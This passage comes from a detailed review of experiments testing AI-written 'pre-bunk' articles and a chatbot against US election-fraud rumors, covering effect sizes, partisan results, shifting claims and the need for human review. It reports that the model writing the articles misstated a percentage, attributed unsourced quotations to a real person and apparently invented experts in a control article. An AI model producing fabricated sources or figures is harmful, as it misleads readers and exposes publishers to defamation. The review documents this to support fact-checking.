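The pre-bunk worked very well against the voter-rolls article, the most damaging piece of misinformation. Average belief in the control group rose by 1.01 points, more than twice the overall figure, but in the pre-bunk group it rose by only 0.05 points, from 4.68 to 4.73.

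The pre-bunk's explanation of placeholder dates may account for some of this. The Breitbart article reports that New Jersey's rolls contained more than 33,500 registrations with "placeholder or fictitious dates of birth." To most readers that sounds like evidence of fraud. Someone who had read the pre-bunk a minute earlier would already know an innocent explanation for this number, one of the most alarming in the article. The general advice about checking sources probably helped less, since some form of it appears in all five pre-bunks.

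The change on hacking looks even larger in the table. The control group's share of believers rose by 6 points, while the pre-bunk group's fell by 5.4. But the pre-bunk group happened to start almost 5 points higher, and a group that starts unusually high by chance tends to fall back on its own. At the follow-up, the pre-bunk group's share of believers was higher than the control group's, though still below where it started.

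After the control group read the misinformation article about the blue shift, its share of believers rose by only about 1 point, well within the range of chance. The article may have been too cautious to persuade readers. In it, von Spakovsky repeatedly says that the reports would need confirmation, and he concedes, "I don't have evidence of misconduct." By August 2024, voters had also been hearing about late-night batches of ballots for nearly four years, so the interview may have told them little new.

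If an article doesn't raise belief in a rumor, a pre-bunk has no rise to prevent, but it can still lower belief below its starting point. This seems to have happened with voting machines. The article on that rumor also barely changed belief in the control group, but the share of believers in the pre-bunk group fell by 3.7 percentage points. On the blue shift, that share rose by 1.8 points.

The blue-shift pre-bunk had a weakness that could account for this. It explains that mail ballots lean Democratic in some areas, which is a good reason for a batch to heavily favor one candidate. But the Breitbart article claimed that some batches went *entirely* to Biden. A Democratic lean doesn't explain that, so a skeptical reader could have accepted every fact in the pre-bunk and still found the reports suspicious.

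It is also possible that there was no real effect. By the follow-up, the share of believers in the blue-shift control group had dropped 4.7 points below where it began, even though these people had read misinformation and no rebuttal. The drop was probably due to chance and the loss of some participants between surveys. Shares in groups this small can evidently move by several points for those reasons alone.

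Each rumor had only one pre-bunk and one misinformation article, so there is no way to know whether a result was due to the rumor or to those two texts. The large number of participants makes the estimate of the five pre-bunks' average effect precise, but five articles are still a small sample for predicting how well the tool's next one will work. Their results ranged from almost complete protection to no visible effect.

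### Party differences and backlash

The election fraud rumors in the experiment mostly favored one side. A pre-bunk that helped only Democrats would have been of limited use, since far fewer of them believed the rumors. In their 2025 slides, Linegar and colleagues reported each party's average belief before and right after reading.

| Party | Control group | Pre-bunk group | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
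| Democrats | 2.60 → 3.30 | 2.67 → 2.82 | −0.20 |
| Independents | 4.76 → 5.09 | 4.52 → 4.44 | −0.29 |
| Republicans | 7.26 → 7.51 | 7.28 → 6.99 | −0.23 |

The effect was about the same size in all three groups, and each result is very unlikely to be due to chance. Among Democrats, the pre-bunk mostly kept belief in the rumors from rising, while Republicans who read one ended up believing the rumors less than they had at the start.

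The misinformation raised average belief most among Democrats, even though all five articles came from a right-wing site. Democrats' belief had the most room to rise, because many of them started near zero. But few of them became believers, as someone who goes from 1 to 2 is only slightly less certain that the rumor is false. In the control group, the share who rated their rumor above 5, meaning they leaned toward believing it, rose by 3.6 points among Democrats and 5.8 points among Republicans.

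The team also looked for backlash, where a pre-bunk makes some group believe its rumor more. Backlash was plausible because the pre-bunks dismiss claims that about three-quarters of Republican participants leaned toward believing, and the one on the blue shift borrows a slogan from Trump's supporters. A reader who felt insulted might have defended the rumor.

The averages show the opposite, and the published abstract reports "no evidence of partisan backlash." The results for smaller groups give little cause for concern either. For example, among Republicans who read the pre-bunk on voter fraud, the share of believers rose from 76.9 to 78.5 percent, but the group had only about 130 people, so this is an increase of two believers. The Republican control group for the same rumor also gained two.

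Average belief in the rumors could fall even if some Republicans reacted with backlash, becoming angrier and more convinced, as long as a larger number softened. Detecting this would require knowing how each person would have answered without the pre-bunk, which can't be measured in this type of experiment. In practice, officials who publish such articles need not expect to make Republicans as a group more suspicious.

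Pre-bunking is unlikely to win over most Republicans. After reading a pre-bunk and then the misinformation, 73.5 percent of Republicans still rated their rumor above 5, compared with 81.6 percent in the control group.

Much of the effect that lasted to the follow-up seems to come from independents. Among independents who had read a pre-bunk, the share of believers fell from 42.7 percent at the start to 37.6 percent, while the share in the control group stayed at about 40 percent. Among Democrats and Republicans, the changes in the pre-bunk and control groups were within about a percentage point of each other. The team said in its preregistration that it would examine partisanship but didn't include a specific plan for analyzing it, so the pattern is best treated as a lead for a later study.

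### True facts and missing hypotheses

A successful pre-bunk should make people doubt false claims but not true ones. An article that tells readers to be wary of shocking stories and to ask who benefits could also make them more cynical about accurate information. The team could check for this because participants had rated five true facts about elections as well as the five rumors. If belief in both had fallen, the pre-bunk would have been spreading general distrust.

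Caltech's announcement says the researchers measured confidence in true facts, but neither it nor the published abstract gives a result. The preprint's regression tables cover only the rumors and confidence in the vote count. Confidence in the count was slightly higher in the pre-bunk group right after reading, which makes a large rise in general cynicism unlikely. But this doesn't show how pre-bunking affected confidence in the facts, since someone can trust the count and still be unsure how officials test voting machines.

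The team also left two of its preregistered hypotheses out of the preprint, citing a lack of space. One was that a pre-bunk would reduce belief in all five rumors, including those it didn't mention. If a pre-bunk on voter rolls also made people more skeptical of rumors about hacking, officials could cover many rumors with a few articles.

In their second experiment, Linegar and colleagues found that pre-bunking also lowered belief in rumors it hadn't addressed. But that experiment used chatbots for most participants, so its result can't simply replace the missing one.

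The other missing hypothesis was that pre-bunks would have less effect on people who started out believing more of the rumors. This would have tested how well a pre-bunk works on people who already believe a rumor. The results by party offer a partial answer, because Republicans started with much higher belief and responded about as strongly as Democrats did. But party is a crude substitute for belief, since about a quarter of Republicans did not lean toward believing their assigned rumor and about a fifth of Democrats did.

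Lack of space could explain why the preprint's main text leaves out the tests of two predictions, but the supplement has 34 tables and could have held two more. Without them, readers can't tell whether those predictions failed. The omission casts little doubt on the main result, which was the first hypothesis listed and holds with or without the statistical adjustments. The team promised to release its data with the published paper, so other researchers should be able to run the missing tests.

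### The limits of the design

The experiment's timing favored the pre-bunk more than any other feature of its design, because participants read the misinformation within minutes of the pre-bunk, while the refutation was still fresh in their minds. An election official who publishes a pre-bunk in September hopes it will still help a voter who encounters the rumor in November. The follow-up didn't test this, because participants had read both articles with no delay between them. It measured how long a difference in belief lasted afterward.

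The pre-bunks also matched the Breitbart articles unusually well, because Claude had been given the same article that participants later read. It is unclear how much this helped, since the pre-bunks did not address several of the Breitbart articles' main arguments.

No group in the experiment read a pre-bunk without the misinformation. A fuller design would have had four groups, reading the pre-bunk alone, the misinformation alone, both, or neither. The group that read the pre-bunk alone would have shown how the protection works and whether a pre-bunk is safe for people who would otherwise never have come across the rumor. A published pre-bunk will reach many such people, and its weakened version of the rumor may be the first they see. The experiment shows that a pre-bunk is better than nothing for people who then read misinformation, but it did not test whether this is true for everyone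 else.

Because the opening questions asked about all five rumors, every participant had seen a statement of the assigned rumor before reading the pre-bunk. This probably made little difference here, since most voters had already heard some version of these rumors, but it could matter more with a new one.

The participants also had no choice about what to read. Outside a survey, many people won't read a pre-bunk, and those who most need one may be the most likely to ignore it. Inoculation may also encourage people to avoid misinformation, but the Caltech-led experiment could not have detected this benefit because everybody had to read the Breitbart article. In *Inoculation discourages consumption of news from unreliable sources*, Chun, Durbin and colleagues (2024) tested inoculation against misleading messages from dubious experts and measured both what people chose to read and what they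 believed. Inoculated participants were less likely to choose unreliable sources, but inoculation failed to neutralize the misinformation.

Finally, the results rely on participants' own reports of what they believed. The pre-bunk group had just read an article calling their rumor false, and some of them may have lowered their rating because they guessed that the researchers wanted them to. The control group hadn't read anything that would suggest this. Such guessing is less likely to explain the difference at the follow-up, when the article was no longer fresh in participants' minds, but that difference is also much smaller. The team didn't measure whether participants went on to share the rumor, argue about it or vote differently.

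## Did it make voters trust elections more?

The pre-bunks did not leave voters more confident in elections than they were at the start. Reading misinformation lowered people's confidence that officials would count the nation's ballots accurately, and a pre-bunk roughly halved that drop. By the follow-up survey, that benefit had disappeared.

Weakening belief in a rumor doesn't guarantee that voters will trust the count more, and the team measured the two separately. A voter can accept that the strange birth dates on New Jersey's rolls are placeholders and still suspect that officials somewhere are cheating. Another can half-believe a story about hacked machines but trust the result because they doubt that the hackers changed many votes.

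### Whose ballots?

Researchers have measured trust in the count in much the same way for nearly two decades. They ask voters how confident they are that officials counted their ballot as intended, then ask the same about ballots in their county, their state and the country. Alvarez co-wrote one of the studies that Linegar and colleagues credit with establishing this approach. The August 2024 experiment left out the state question and asked the other three about the coming election.

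The same person can give quite different answers to the three questions. Most voters have some direct experience of voting in their own area, but nearly everything they know about counting in other states comes from the news and social media, where rumors spread.

The team used the national question as its main measure of trust and put the other two in the supplement. In their paper on the second experiment, Linegar and colleagues argue that their rumors concern elections nationwide, so answering them should change what people think about the national count more than what they think about their own ballot. The same reasoning mostly fits the August articles, since a story about New Jersey's voter rolls gives someone in Ohio little reason to worry about their own vote.

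The result depends on which ballots voters were asked about, because only confidence in the national count clearly changed. For ballots in the voter's county, the treatment effect right after reading was 0.089 points on the 0-to-10 scale (standard error 0.047), just short of statistical significance, and at the follow-up it was −0.002 (0.052). For the voter's own ballot, the effect was close to zero at the follow-up, at −0.019 (0.049), and also right after reading among people assigned the voter-fraud rumor, at −0.033 (0.107).

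In their 2025 slides, Linegar and colleagues predicted higher confidence "that their votes will be accurately counted," which describes the question about voters' own ballots at least as well as the one about the national count. Picking whichever of the three questions worked is unlikely to explain the result, because the national estimate is more than four standard errors from zero, far too strong to come from three tries. The team's second experiment also found an immediate effect on the national question and no significant effect on the other two. But the finding covers only confidence in the national count, not trust in elections generally.

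### A smaller fall

In the control group, average national count confidence fell from 6.62 to 6.25 after people read the misinformation article. In the pre-bunk group, it fell from 6.69 to 6.52. The simplest estimate of the treatment effect is therefore:

(6.52 − 6.69) − (6.25 − 6.62) = −0.17 + 0.37 = 0.20

Using a regression, the team estimated that the tool raised voters' trust in elections by 0.189 points (standard error 0.046). The true effect is probably between 0.10 and 0.28 points, so it is very unlikely to be zero. But it is small, about a third the size of the immediate effect on rumor belief.

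At the follow-up, the estimate was 0.015 (0.054), and both groups were back near their starting levels. The team had predicted that the effect would last. The results are consistent with a lasting gain of at most about a tenth of a point.

According to the preprint, the effect "dissipates within a week." As with rumor belief, the gap closed largely because the control group's trust recovered without a pre-bunk, rather than because the pre-bunk wore off.

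### Results by party

Republicans had by far the lowest confidence in the national count, so their confidence had the most room to rise. The 2025 slides show each party's average confidence before and right after reading. The last column is the pre-bunk group's change minus the control group's.

| Party | Control group | Pre-bunk group | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 8.41 → 8.15 | 8.37 → 8.36 | 0.25 |
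| Independents | 6.46 → 6.04 | 6.33 → 6.17 | 0.26 |
| Republicans | 4.97 → 4.53 | 5.31 → 4.98 | 0.11 |

On these figures, the pre-bunk prevented almost all of the fall among Democrats but only about a quarter of it among Republicans. The Republican difference was not statistically significant either (p = 0.133). Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 13 percent of the time.

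However, the comparison probably understates the pre-bunk's effect. The Republicans who received one happened to start 0.34 points above the Republican control group, so some of their fall was probably a drift back toward normal. The team's regression, which adjusts for starting confidence, gives immediate effects of about 0.17 points for Democrats, 0.18 for independents and 0.22 for Republicans. The differences between these estimates could easily be due to chance. The estimates fit the team's claim that the effect held across party lines, but they are too imprecise to show that it was equally large in each group.

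Even the Republican estimate is tiny beside the gap between the parties, which was more than 3 points before anyone read anything.

Much of the lasting effect on rumor belief seems to have come from independents, but there is no sign that their doubts about the rumor turned into trust in the count. At the follow-up, the estimated effect on their confidence in the national count was about −0.11 points, which could easily be due to chance.

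### The team's explanation and the booster proposal

In the preprint, the team suggests that facts may be enough to counter a specific rumor but not to change broader, more settled distrust. Someone who has doubted elections for years probably has many reasons, and a pre-bunk about voter rolls might remove only one of them.

The team also suggests that confidence might need regular "boosting" with repeated messages that renew the protection. It cites research co-written by van der Linden in which boosters aimed at memory strengthened long-term resistance to misinformation. The August experiment didn't test a booster.

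A booster that reminds people of the facts makes sense if they forget what they read, but it shouldn't help much if they have a settled distrust that the facts never changed. The control group's confidence also recovered by itself, so a booster a week later would have had no lost confidence to restore. It might still be useful just before people encounter the next rumor.

The preprint's other proposal, a more intensive treatment, has better support from later research.

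### Can correcting one claim change wider trust?

The team's view that corrections have narrow effects is consistent with most earlier research. *The Narrow Reach of Targeted Corrections* (Carey, Chun and colleagues, 2024) tested this after the 2022 election for governor of Arizona. The losing Republican candidate, Kari Lake, and her allies had falsely claimed that ballot-printing problems in Maricopa County were part of a plot to suppress conservative votes. In December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 2,896 people to read either a fact-check of this claim or an article about birdwatching.

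The fact-check made people less likely to believe that the problems had affected only conservative areas or that Lake's opponent had won through fraud. But it had no measurable effect on their confidence in the 2022 or 2020 elections, or on their beliefs about how common fraud is nationwide.

Carey and colleagues didn't make participants read misinformation first, so their study tested whether a correction could raise trust above its ordinary level. The Caltech-led experiment tested whether a pre-bunk could limit a fall in trust. The findings are compatible, because neither team found that answering one claim raised general trust above where it started.

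This need not mean that people are irrational. Carey and colleagues point out that new evidence should change a general belief only as far as it bears on that belief. Learning that one county's printers failed for innocent reasons gives people little evidence about fraud in the other 49 states. People can also accept a fact and explain it in a way that protects their wider view, for example by deciding that Arizona was an exception.

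Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024), an evidence review for policymakers, similarly found that corrections work best against the specific claim they address and are less effective at strengthening general belief in the integrity of elections. It also found that corrections don't make people distrust accurate information, so they carry little risk.

At least one experiment, by Bailard, Porter and Gross, is a partial exception. Carey and colleagues report that participants' confidence in the 2020 election increased after they saw fact-checks of six false claims by Donald Trump. Three of the six fact-checks concerned US elections generally, so they bore more directly on the broader belief. But the gain did not extend to Republicans, according to a later paper by another team.

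That paper is also the best evidence that facts can reduce settled distrust. For *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans’ Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues (2026) recruited 871 conservative Republicans in the four days before the 2024 presidential election. Half worked through about 24 modules on subjects such as non-citizen voting and how officials track ballots, with infographics and an AI tutor that could explain the material. The other half took the same kind of course on the three branches of government. Both groups had an incentive to learn the facts, but the researchers made it clear that nobody would be rewarded for changing their mind.

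The election course raised general confidence in US elections by 9.6 points on a 0-to-100 scale, and by 14.7 points among people who started below the midpoint. It also raised expectations for the 2024 election by 8.5 points, even though the modules never discussed that election directly. The effects were still present two weeks later, but by then Trump had won, which gave Republicans in both groups a new reason to trust the count.

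On the same 0-to-100 scale, the immediate effect of a Caltech-led pre-bunk would be about 1.9 points. The comparison is rough because the two studies asked different questions, but a fivefold difference is too large for wording alone to explain. These people's distrust should also have been the hardest to shift.

Participants who did better on the final quiz gained more confidence, but only in the group that had studied elections. This suggests that learning the facts changed their minds. It isn't proof, because people who were already more open to the material might also have studied it harder.

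The course also differed from a pre-bunk by covering many claims, taking much longer, and correcting false fraud claims from Democrats as well as Republicans, which may have made it seem fairer. Stagnaro and colleagues can't say how much each difference mattered. Still, their result suggests that the team's explanation is slightly too pessimistic. Facts probably can change settled distrust, but one short article doesn't contain enough of them.

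This doesn't help election officials much, since few voters would work through 24 modules without an incentive. A set of AI-written pre-bunks covering many rumors might deliver some of the same material more cheaply, but the team didn't test the effect of reading several.

Linegar has since tried another approach, "Pre-Bolstering," which defends trust in an institution before rumors target it. *On (Mis)Information* (Linegar, 2026), a doctoral thesis, introduces the idea and describes an experiment on it with 4,338 voters. Pre-Bolstering addresses trust in the institution directly, whereas a pre-bunk has to influence that trust by countering a single rumor.

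### How the claims narrowed

The team's claims about trust became more modest with each version of the paper, although the experiment stayed the same. The subtitle of the first preprint, from October 2024, said that AI-assisted interventions "Increase Confidence in American Elections." In the abstract, Linegar and colleagues wrote that confidence had increased after the treatment, but claimed a lasting effect only for rumor belief.

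Confidence fell in both groups. The word "increase" in the title is defensible as technical language, because researchers often use it to mean higher than in the control group, but most readers would assume that people ended up trusting elections more than before. In slides from February 2025, the team kept the title but concluded that pre-bunks were only "temporarily effective" at raising confidence.

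The June 2025 preprint has a new subtitle about "protecting" confidence, which is closer to the result. But its abstract still includes the claim that confidence increased, and the much larger claim that the method is a defense against false narratives "across all domains." The experiment covered only five election rumors. Whether the same prompt would work on a vaccine rumor remains an open question, partly because the facts about a new disease may be less settled than the rules for counting ballots.

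The published abstract, which WashU reproduced, corrects both problems. It says the pre-bunks "modestly offset declines" in confidence in national election administration. It limits the claim about fast, AI-written pre-bunks to election integrity and leaves public health and climate to future work.

Caltech's announcement of the published paper correctly says that the tool limited a decrease in election confidence, but it adds that this effect was "still measurable a week later." In the preprint, the effect on belief in the rumors was still measurable after a week, but the effect on confidence in the count had shrunk to almost nothing.

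## Can the articles be used without a person checking each one?

Someone should still check each article before publishing it. The experiment gives good evidence that unreviewed articles can weaken belief in a rumor. But the team didn't score the articles for accuracy, and the published texts contain a wrong percentage, quotations without a source and at least one argument that could support a rumor.

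### What the team claims

The team's case for speed and low cost depends on not needing an expert for every article. In their preprint, Linegar and colleagues imagine a system that learns of new rumors, writes pre-bunks for them and delivers those to people who haven't yet seen the misinformation. One person could read everything such a system wrote if there were only a handful of rumors per election, but if there were hundreds, reading would become the slowest step and experts would again be in short supply, though less severely. The tool would still save work, because checking an article takes less time than writing one, but it would no longer run at the "machine speed" the team mentions in both the preprint and the published abstract.

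The two universities describe the role of people differently. Caltech says the tool can produce articles for new rumors "without the need for further human review." In WashU's announcement, Savat writes that human experts "remain essential for developing and refining interventions." Both can be true if experts are needed while the team is writing the prompt but not afterward. But an official who saw only Caltech's version could reasonably publish an article without reading it. The team is more careful in the published abstract, which WashU reproduced. There it claims only a large reduction in human effort per rumor and says the online demonstration "drafts" articles, which implies that somebody will read them.

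Linegar told Caltech that purely AI-written pre-bunks were "just as effective" as those with human feedback, and Savat calls them "no less effective." The experiment supports only the weakest of the three claims, which the team makes in the body of the preprint, that it found no evidence of a difference.

### One rumor against four

Experts had reviewed drafts only for the voter-fraud rumor, so the team compared the "human-assisted" pre-bunk on that rumor with the average of the "purely AI-written" pre-bunks on voter rolls, hacking, the blue shift and voting machines.

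The preprint's tables support this. One table lists the pre-bunk's effect on rumor belief in the human-reviewed group as −0.477 points, and another lists the effect for the voter-fraud rumor as −0.476. Both estimates are for the same people, and they differ because the two statistical models are slightly different.

This comparison can't separate the effect of review from other things specific to voter fraud, including the Breitbart article that participants read about it. In the control group, which got no pre-bunk, belief after reading the misinformation was 0.238 points higher (standard error 0.101) for the other four rumors than for voter fraud, after adjusting for initial belief. Most of that gap comes from the voter-rolls misinformation, which was by far the most persuasive. A pre-bunk can prevent more of an increase in belief when the misinformation is persuasive, so the AI-only articles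 had more room to show a large effect. The team notes in the preprint's abstract that some of these articles achieved "larger protective effects," but the published abstract leaves this out.

The team says it used the reviewers' comments to change the prompt, not to edit Claude's text. If so, Claude wrote all five articles from the same final prompt, and the "human-reviewed" article, on voter fraud, differs from the other four mainly in that people had read and approved it.

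This makes the comparison more useful for answering a different question, whether a prompt tuned on one rumor still works on others. Compared with the control group, the four AI-only articles lowered belief by an average of about 0.57 points, far more than chance could explain. This is the team's best evidence that the method scales, and it doesn't depend on how the reviewed article performed.

Review could still have a benefit that the average doesn't show. Reviewers probably help most by catching the occasional weak article, rather than by improving typical ones. For example, an expert who read the blue-shift pre-bunk beside the Breitbart article might well have noticed the gap in the pre-bunk's explanation. If fixing that gap had made the article half a point more effective, the average for the four AI-only articles would have improved by only 0.125 points (0.5 ÷ 4), too little for this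 experiment to detect.

A direct test would compare reviewed and unreviewed articles about the same rumors. Claude could write several articles about each rumor, experts could review and correct half of them, and the survey could randomly assign people to read one kind or the other.

### Why finding no difference doesn't show equality

The AI-only articles lowered belief by 0.096 points more than the reviewed article did, with a standard error of 0.146. This difference is not statistically significant, and the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.38 points in favor of the AI-only articles to 0.19 points against them. A shortfall of 0.19 points would mean losing about 40 percent of the reviewed article's effect.

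This comparison found no difference, but it may have been too small to detect one. It is much less precise than the main result, which had a standard error of 0.066. Only 834 of the 4,293 participants were assigned the voter-fraud rumor, and about half of those were in the control group. Comparing two effects also combines the uncertainty in both.

Researchers who want to show that two treatments are about equal can use an equivalence test. They decide beforehand on the largest difference that wouldn't matter, such as 0.1 points, then check whether the whole plausible range for the difference falls within that limit. The team had no such limit because it didn't preregister the comparison, which it acknowledges in the preprint. A limit of 0.1 points would have required roughly eight times as many participants, assuming the same split between rumors.

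The table compares the AI-only articles with the reviewed one on the experiment's two main outcomes. A positive number means the AI-only articles did better.

| Outcome | AI-only advantage, in points | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Rumor belief, right after reading | +0.10 | −0.19 to +0.38 |
| Rumor belief, at the follow-up | −0.12 | −0.45 to +0.20 |
| National count confidence, right after reading | −0.15 | −0.37 to +0.07 |
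| National count confidence, at the follow-up | −0.11 | −0.37 to +0.15 |

Three of the four estimates favor the reviewed article. The largest gap is in confidence in the national count right after reading, which the reviewed article raised by 0.311 points relative to the control group and the AI-only articles raised by about 0.161. None of these differences is significant, and they may have more to do with the rumors than with the review, so they don't show that review helps. But the results are also too imprecise to support "just as effective", especially at the follow-up. By then a pre-bunk's average effect on rumor belief was only 0.167 points, so a shortfall of 0.45 would be more than twice the entire effect.

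The team also never compared Claude's pre-bunks with ones written wholly by a person, so the experiment can't show whether Claude writes them better or worse than an expert does. The second experiment can't show this either, because AI wrote all of its material. Linegar and colleagues say that it compares articles with chatbots, not AI with human authors.

How much this matters depends on who would use the tool. A county election office with nobody free to write pre-bunks would otherwise publish nothing, so the control group is a fair stand-in for its situation. An organization that already employs experienced writers can't tell from these experiments what it would lose by using a model instead.

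### Persuasion and accuracy

The experiment measured what people believed after reading a pre-bunk, and a pre-bunk with a factual error can weaken belief in a false rumor as effectively as an accurate pre-bunk can. The voter-fraud article misstates a percentage by a factor of ten but still lowered belief by about half a point. Participants rated the rumor rather than the pre-bunk, so we can't tell whether any of them noticed the error.

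Readers probably can't be counted on to catch such errors. Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) found that a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning whether its byline was human or AI (*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*). Labeling a pre-bunk as AI-written is still more honest than not labeling it, but it is a poor substitute for getting the facts right.

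Other projects have the opposite gap in their evidence. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a 2026 review, describes a system that identified COVID-19 misinformation with 98 percent accuracy and generated messages to counter it. The developers used stored data and never tested the messages on real users. The 98 percent figure measures how well the system recognized misinformation, not whether its replies were true.

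A current model is unlikely to write an article that supports the rumor. The Brennan Center, a policy institute that works on voting, tested popular chatbots in 2026 on falsehoods such as rigged voting machines and mass voter fraud. The chatbots consistently disputed them, according to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026). The more likely problem is that an article reaches the right conclusion but includes a wrong or invented detail.

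### Mistakes in the published articles

The clearest mistake is in the voter-fraud article. Claude wrote that the changes in the Cyber Ninjas recount, 99 more votes for Biden and 261 fewer for Trump, were 0.0017 percent of the votes in Maricopa County. The article puts the total at 2.1 million ballots, so the correct calculation is:

(99 + 261) ÷ 2,100,000 = 0.00017, or about 0.017 percent

The correct figure is just as reassuring, so the mistake doesn't weaken the argument. But it makes the discrepancy look smaller, and anyone who checks the arithmetic can find the error. A reader who already suspects election officials of hiding things could easily think it was deliberate.

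This is also the only article that experts reviewed. Human review prevents factual errors only if reviewers look for them, and these experts were judging whether the article worked as a pre-bunk. Probably nobody was assigned to redo the arithmetic. The team tells the model in the prompt's background note that all facts in the pre-bunks are "carefully verified," but the preprint doesn't describe anyone verifying the facts in the finished articles, so the line seems to be there to make the model more likely to comply.

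The same article attributes dramatic phrases to Doug Logan, chief executive of Cyber Ninjas, including "catastrophic breakdown" and "deep-seated conspiracy." The preprint gives no source for them. They may be real, but Claude was prompted to exaggerate, which is fairly harmless only when the story is about an unnamed state. If Claude exaggerated what a real person said, the pre-bunk itself contains misinformation, and whoever publishes it could face a defamation complaint.

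Another figure in the article is easy to misread. Claude wrote that investigators found one confirmed vote in the name of a dead person among 3,420,565 ballots in Arizona, or 0.00003 percent. The arithmetic is right this time, but the rumor also covers voting by non-citizens, misuse of mail ballots and impersonation of living voters, so a hurried reader could mistake that figure for the rate of all fraud.

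The voting-machines article has a similar problem. It reports that Georgia's full hand recount of 5 million ballots confirmed the result "with a tiny 0.1053% difference," without explaining what differed. A suspicious reader could work out that 0.1053 percent of 5 million is about 5,300 votes, in a state that Biden won by about 12,000. The article doesn't give the number that matters, which is how far the recount changed the gap between the candidates.

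The most harmful passage may be one without any numbers. In the hacking article, Claude wrote that large-scale tampering would leave evidence, such as discrepancies in post-election audits. This is a good argument, but Claude also listed "mismatches with exit polls and pre-election surveys" as evidence. Polls often miss the result for innocent reasons, such as one candidate's supporters being less willing to answer them. In 2020, national polls overestimated Biden's lead by several points. A reader who compared those polls with the result, as the article suggests, would find a mismatch and could take it as a sign of tampering.

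Claude had no facts to work from when it wrote the control article on remote work. The article cites a study of 50 cities by a Dr. Michael Lofton, a redevelopment project by Carlos Mendes and the observations of a transportation expert named Aisha Patel. The preprint has no reference for any of them, and Claude quite possibly made them up. This did not harm the experiment, since the article only had to be unrelated to elections. But the supposed experts sound as credible as the real sources in the other articles, and a reader couldn't tell them apart from the text alone. Claude had CISA's facts when it wrote the pre-bunks, which probably made such inventions less likely there.

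Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, and a current one would be much less likely to misplace a decimal point. It might also avoid the argument about exit polls. Five articles are too few to estimate an error rate even for the old model, and nobody has published a count of errors for whichever model now runs the public demonstration. Even a better model can't account for a county's change to its ballot procedures last week unless somebody gives it that information.

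### What a check before publication would cover

A person first needs to check that the rumor is false, because the prompt leads the model to rebut whatever claim it receives. This can be hard in the days after an election, when officials may still be investigating. If the rumor is partly true, the article should say which part.

The checker should then trace every number, name and quotation to a source, and remove any that have none. They should also recalculate percentages, check what each is a percentage of, and compare general statements about procedure with local rules. In the blue-shift article, for example, Claude wrote that both major parties and independent observers watch the count. Observer rules differ between states, so an official should confirm that this is true locally before repeating it.

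An article can fail even if all its facts are correct, so it is worth reading the pre-bunk beside the misinformation it answers. Doing so would have exposed the missing explanation in the blue-shift article and the omission of bar codes from the hacking article. It is also worth checking separately that the weakened dose doesn't accuse a real person or mock one party's supporters. Ideally, one reader would be someone who has doubts about elections, because such a person would be more likely to notice a borrowed slogan or an argument that could backfire. The team's reviewers were experts in pre-bunking and may not have been well placed to notice these problems.

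The time needed to check an article depends heavily on the article. The voter-fraud pre-bunk contains about a dozen specific claims about real events, and checking them all could take an hour or more. The voter-rolls pre-bunk contains almost none because its figures are hypothetical. An official who knows how the state records missing birth dates could probably check it in a few minutes.

The team could make checking faster by prompting the model to use only the supplied facts and to list the fact behind each sentence, so the checker only has to compare the two. A second model could check the articles first and recalculate the percentages. The team hasn't tested either idea, and neither would catch a mistake in the supplied facts, which could appear in every article. So it makes sense to check those facts slowly, well before an election, and save the quicker checks for the articles written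 once a rumor appears.

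## Does a chatbot work better than an article?

A chatbot probably doesn't work better than an article at weakening belief in a rumor. In the team's second experiment, pre-bunking articles lowered rumor belief by more than twice as much as a chatbot that used the same material. However, few people in the experiment read articles, and some of that gap may be due to chance. The chatbot might raise trust in the national count more than articles do, but the evidence for that is weaker.

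### An experiment in the last days of the campaign

YouGov surveyed 5,432 registered voters from October 24 to November 4, 2024, the day before the presidential election. It surveyed 4,385 of them (81 percent) again on November 11–15, after Donald Trump had won.

Linegar and colleagues tested whether a chatbot conversation works better than an article with the same facts. They randomly assigned about 90 percent of participants to a chatbot and 10 percent to articles, which produced 4,808 chatbot users and 624 article readers. They made the chatbot group larger because they mainly planned to deploy the chatbot and wanted the most precise estimates for it. The articles served as a benchmark.

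Each person also got one of two topics, voter fraud or voter rolls, and either a pre-bunk or control material. Each topic covered two rumors, and everyone finished by reading a short misinformation article on each. The voter-fraud articles were about lawsuits in Arizona and Nevada. The Nevada suit alleged that up to 11,000 non-citizens were registered and that several thousand had voted in 2020, in a state where recent major races had been decided by fewer than 10,000 votes. The voter-rolls articles described dead people on New Mexico's lists and voters more than 150 years old.

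The control group used the same formats as everyone else, which was sensible because any effect of simply talking to a polite AI should appear in both groups. Most of its members chatted with a bot about making a plan to vote and about felony disenfranchisement, the laws that stop some people with criminal convictions from voting. But felony disenfranchisement raises the question of whether elections are fair, so it isn't a neutral subject. The team found little sign that the order of the two subjects mattered, but everyone in the control group got both, so this check can't rule out that the two together changed people's trust.

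The team gave no separate correction afterward, even to control participants who had read two misinformation articles just before voting. The researchers thought repeating false claims might reinforce them, and at the follow-up they saw little sign that belief in the rumors had risen broadly.

### A scripted conversation

OpenAI's GPT-4o, now several generations old, wrote the articles and ran the chatbot. The chatbot worked from the text of the pre-bunking articles and from CISA's election facts, so both formats had the same core content.

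Three AI agents handled each conversation. The first read the participant's message and classified it, for example as an answer, a question, a disagreement or an attempt to take control of the bot. The second kept track of the script and decided whether to move on, repeat a question or ask a follow-up. The third wrote the reply. The chatbot began by offering a refresher on claims of election fraud, then presented the arguments from the first article and asked for a reaction. It did the same with the second article, then asked whether the person now thought differently about the claims. Participants could ask questions or skip ahead, but the chatbot kept returning to its script, which made the exchange closer to a survey interview than to an open conversation with ChatGPT.

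The chatbot could also draw on GPT-4o's general knowledge, so its replies might contain claims that appear in neither the articles nor the CISA facts. This makes it harder to supervise than an article, which an official can check once before publishing it. A chatbot writes new text for each voter, who reads it immediately. Linegar and colleagues do not report checking the conversations for accuracy.

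### How many people used it

Most participants had to leave the survey to use the chatbot on a separate website, then come back. Of the 4,808 people assigned to it, 1,480 (31 percent) sent fewer than three messages, which the team counts as low engagement.

People assigned to a pre-bunking conversation were slightly less likely to engage than those in the control group (67 percent versus 71 percent). The difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0009). Engagement was lowest among Republicans assigned to a pre-bunk, at 64 percent, compared with 71 percent for Republicans in the control group. Some people apparently gave up because they didn't want to discuss election fraud with a chatbot.

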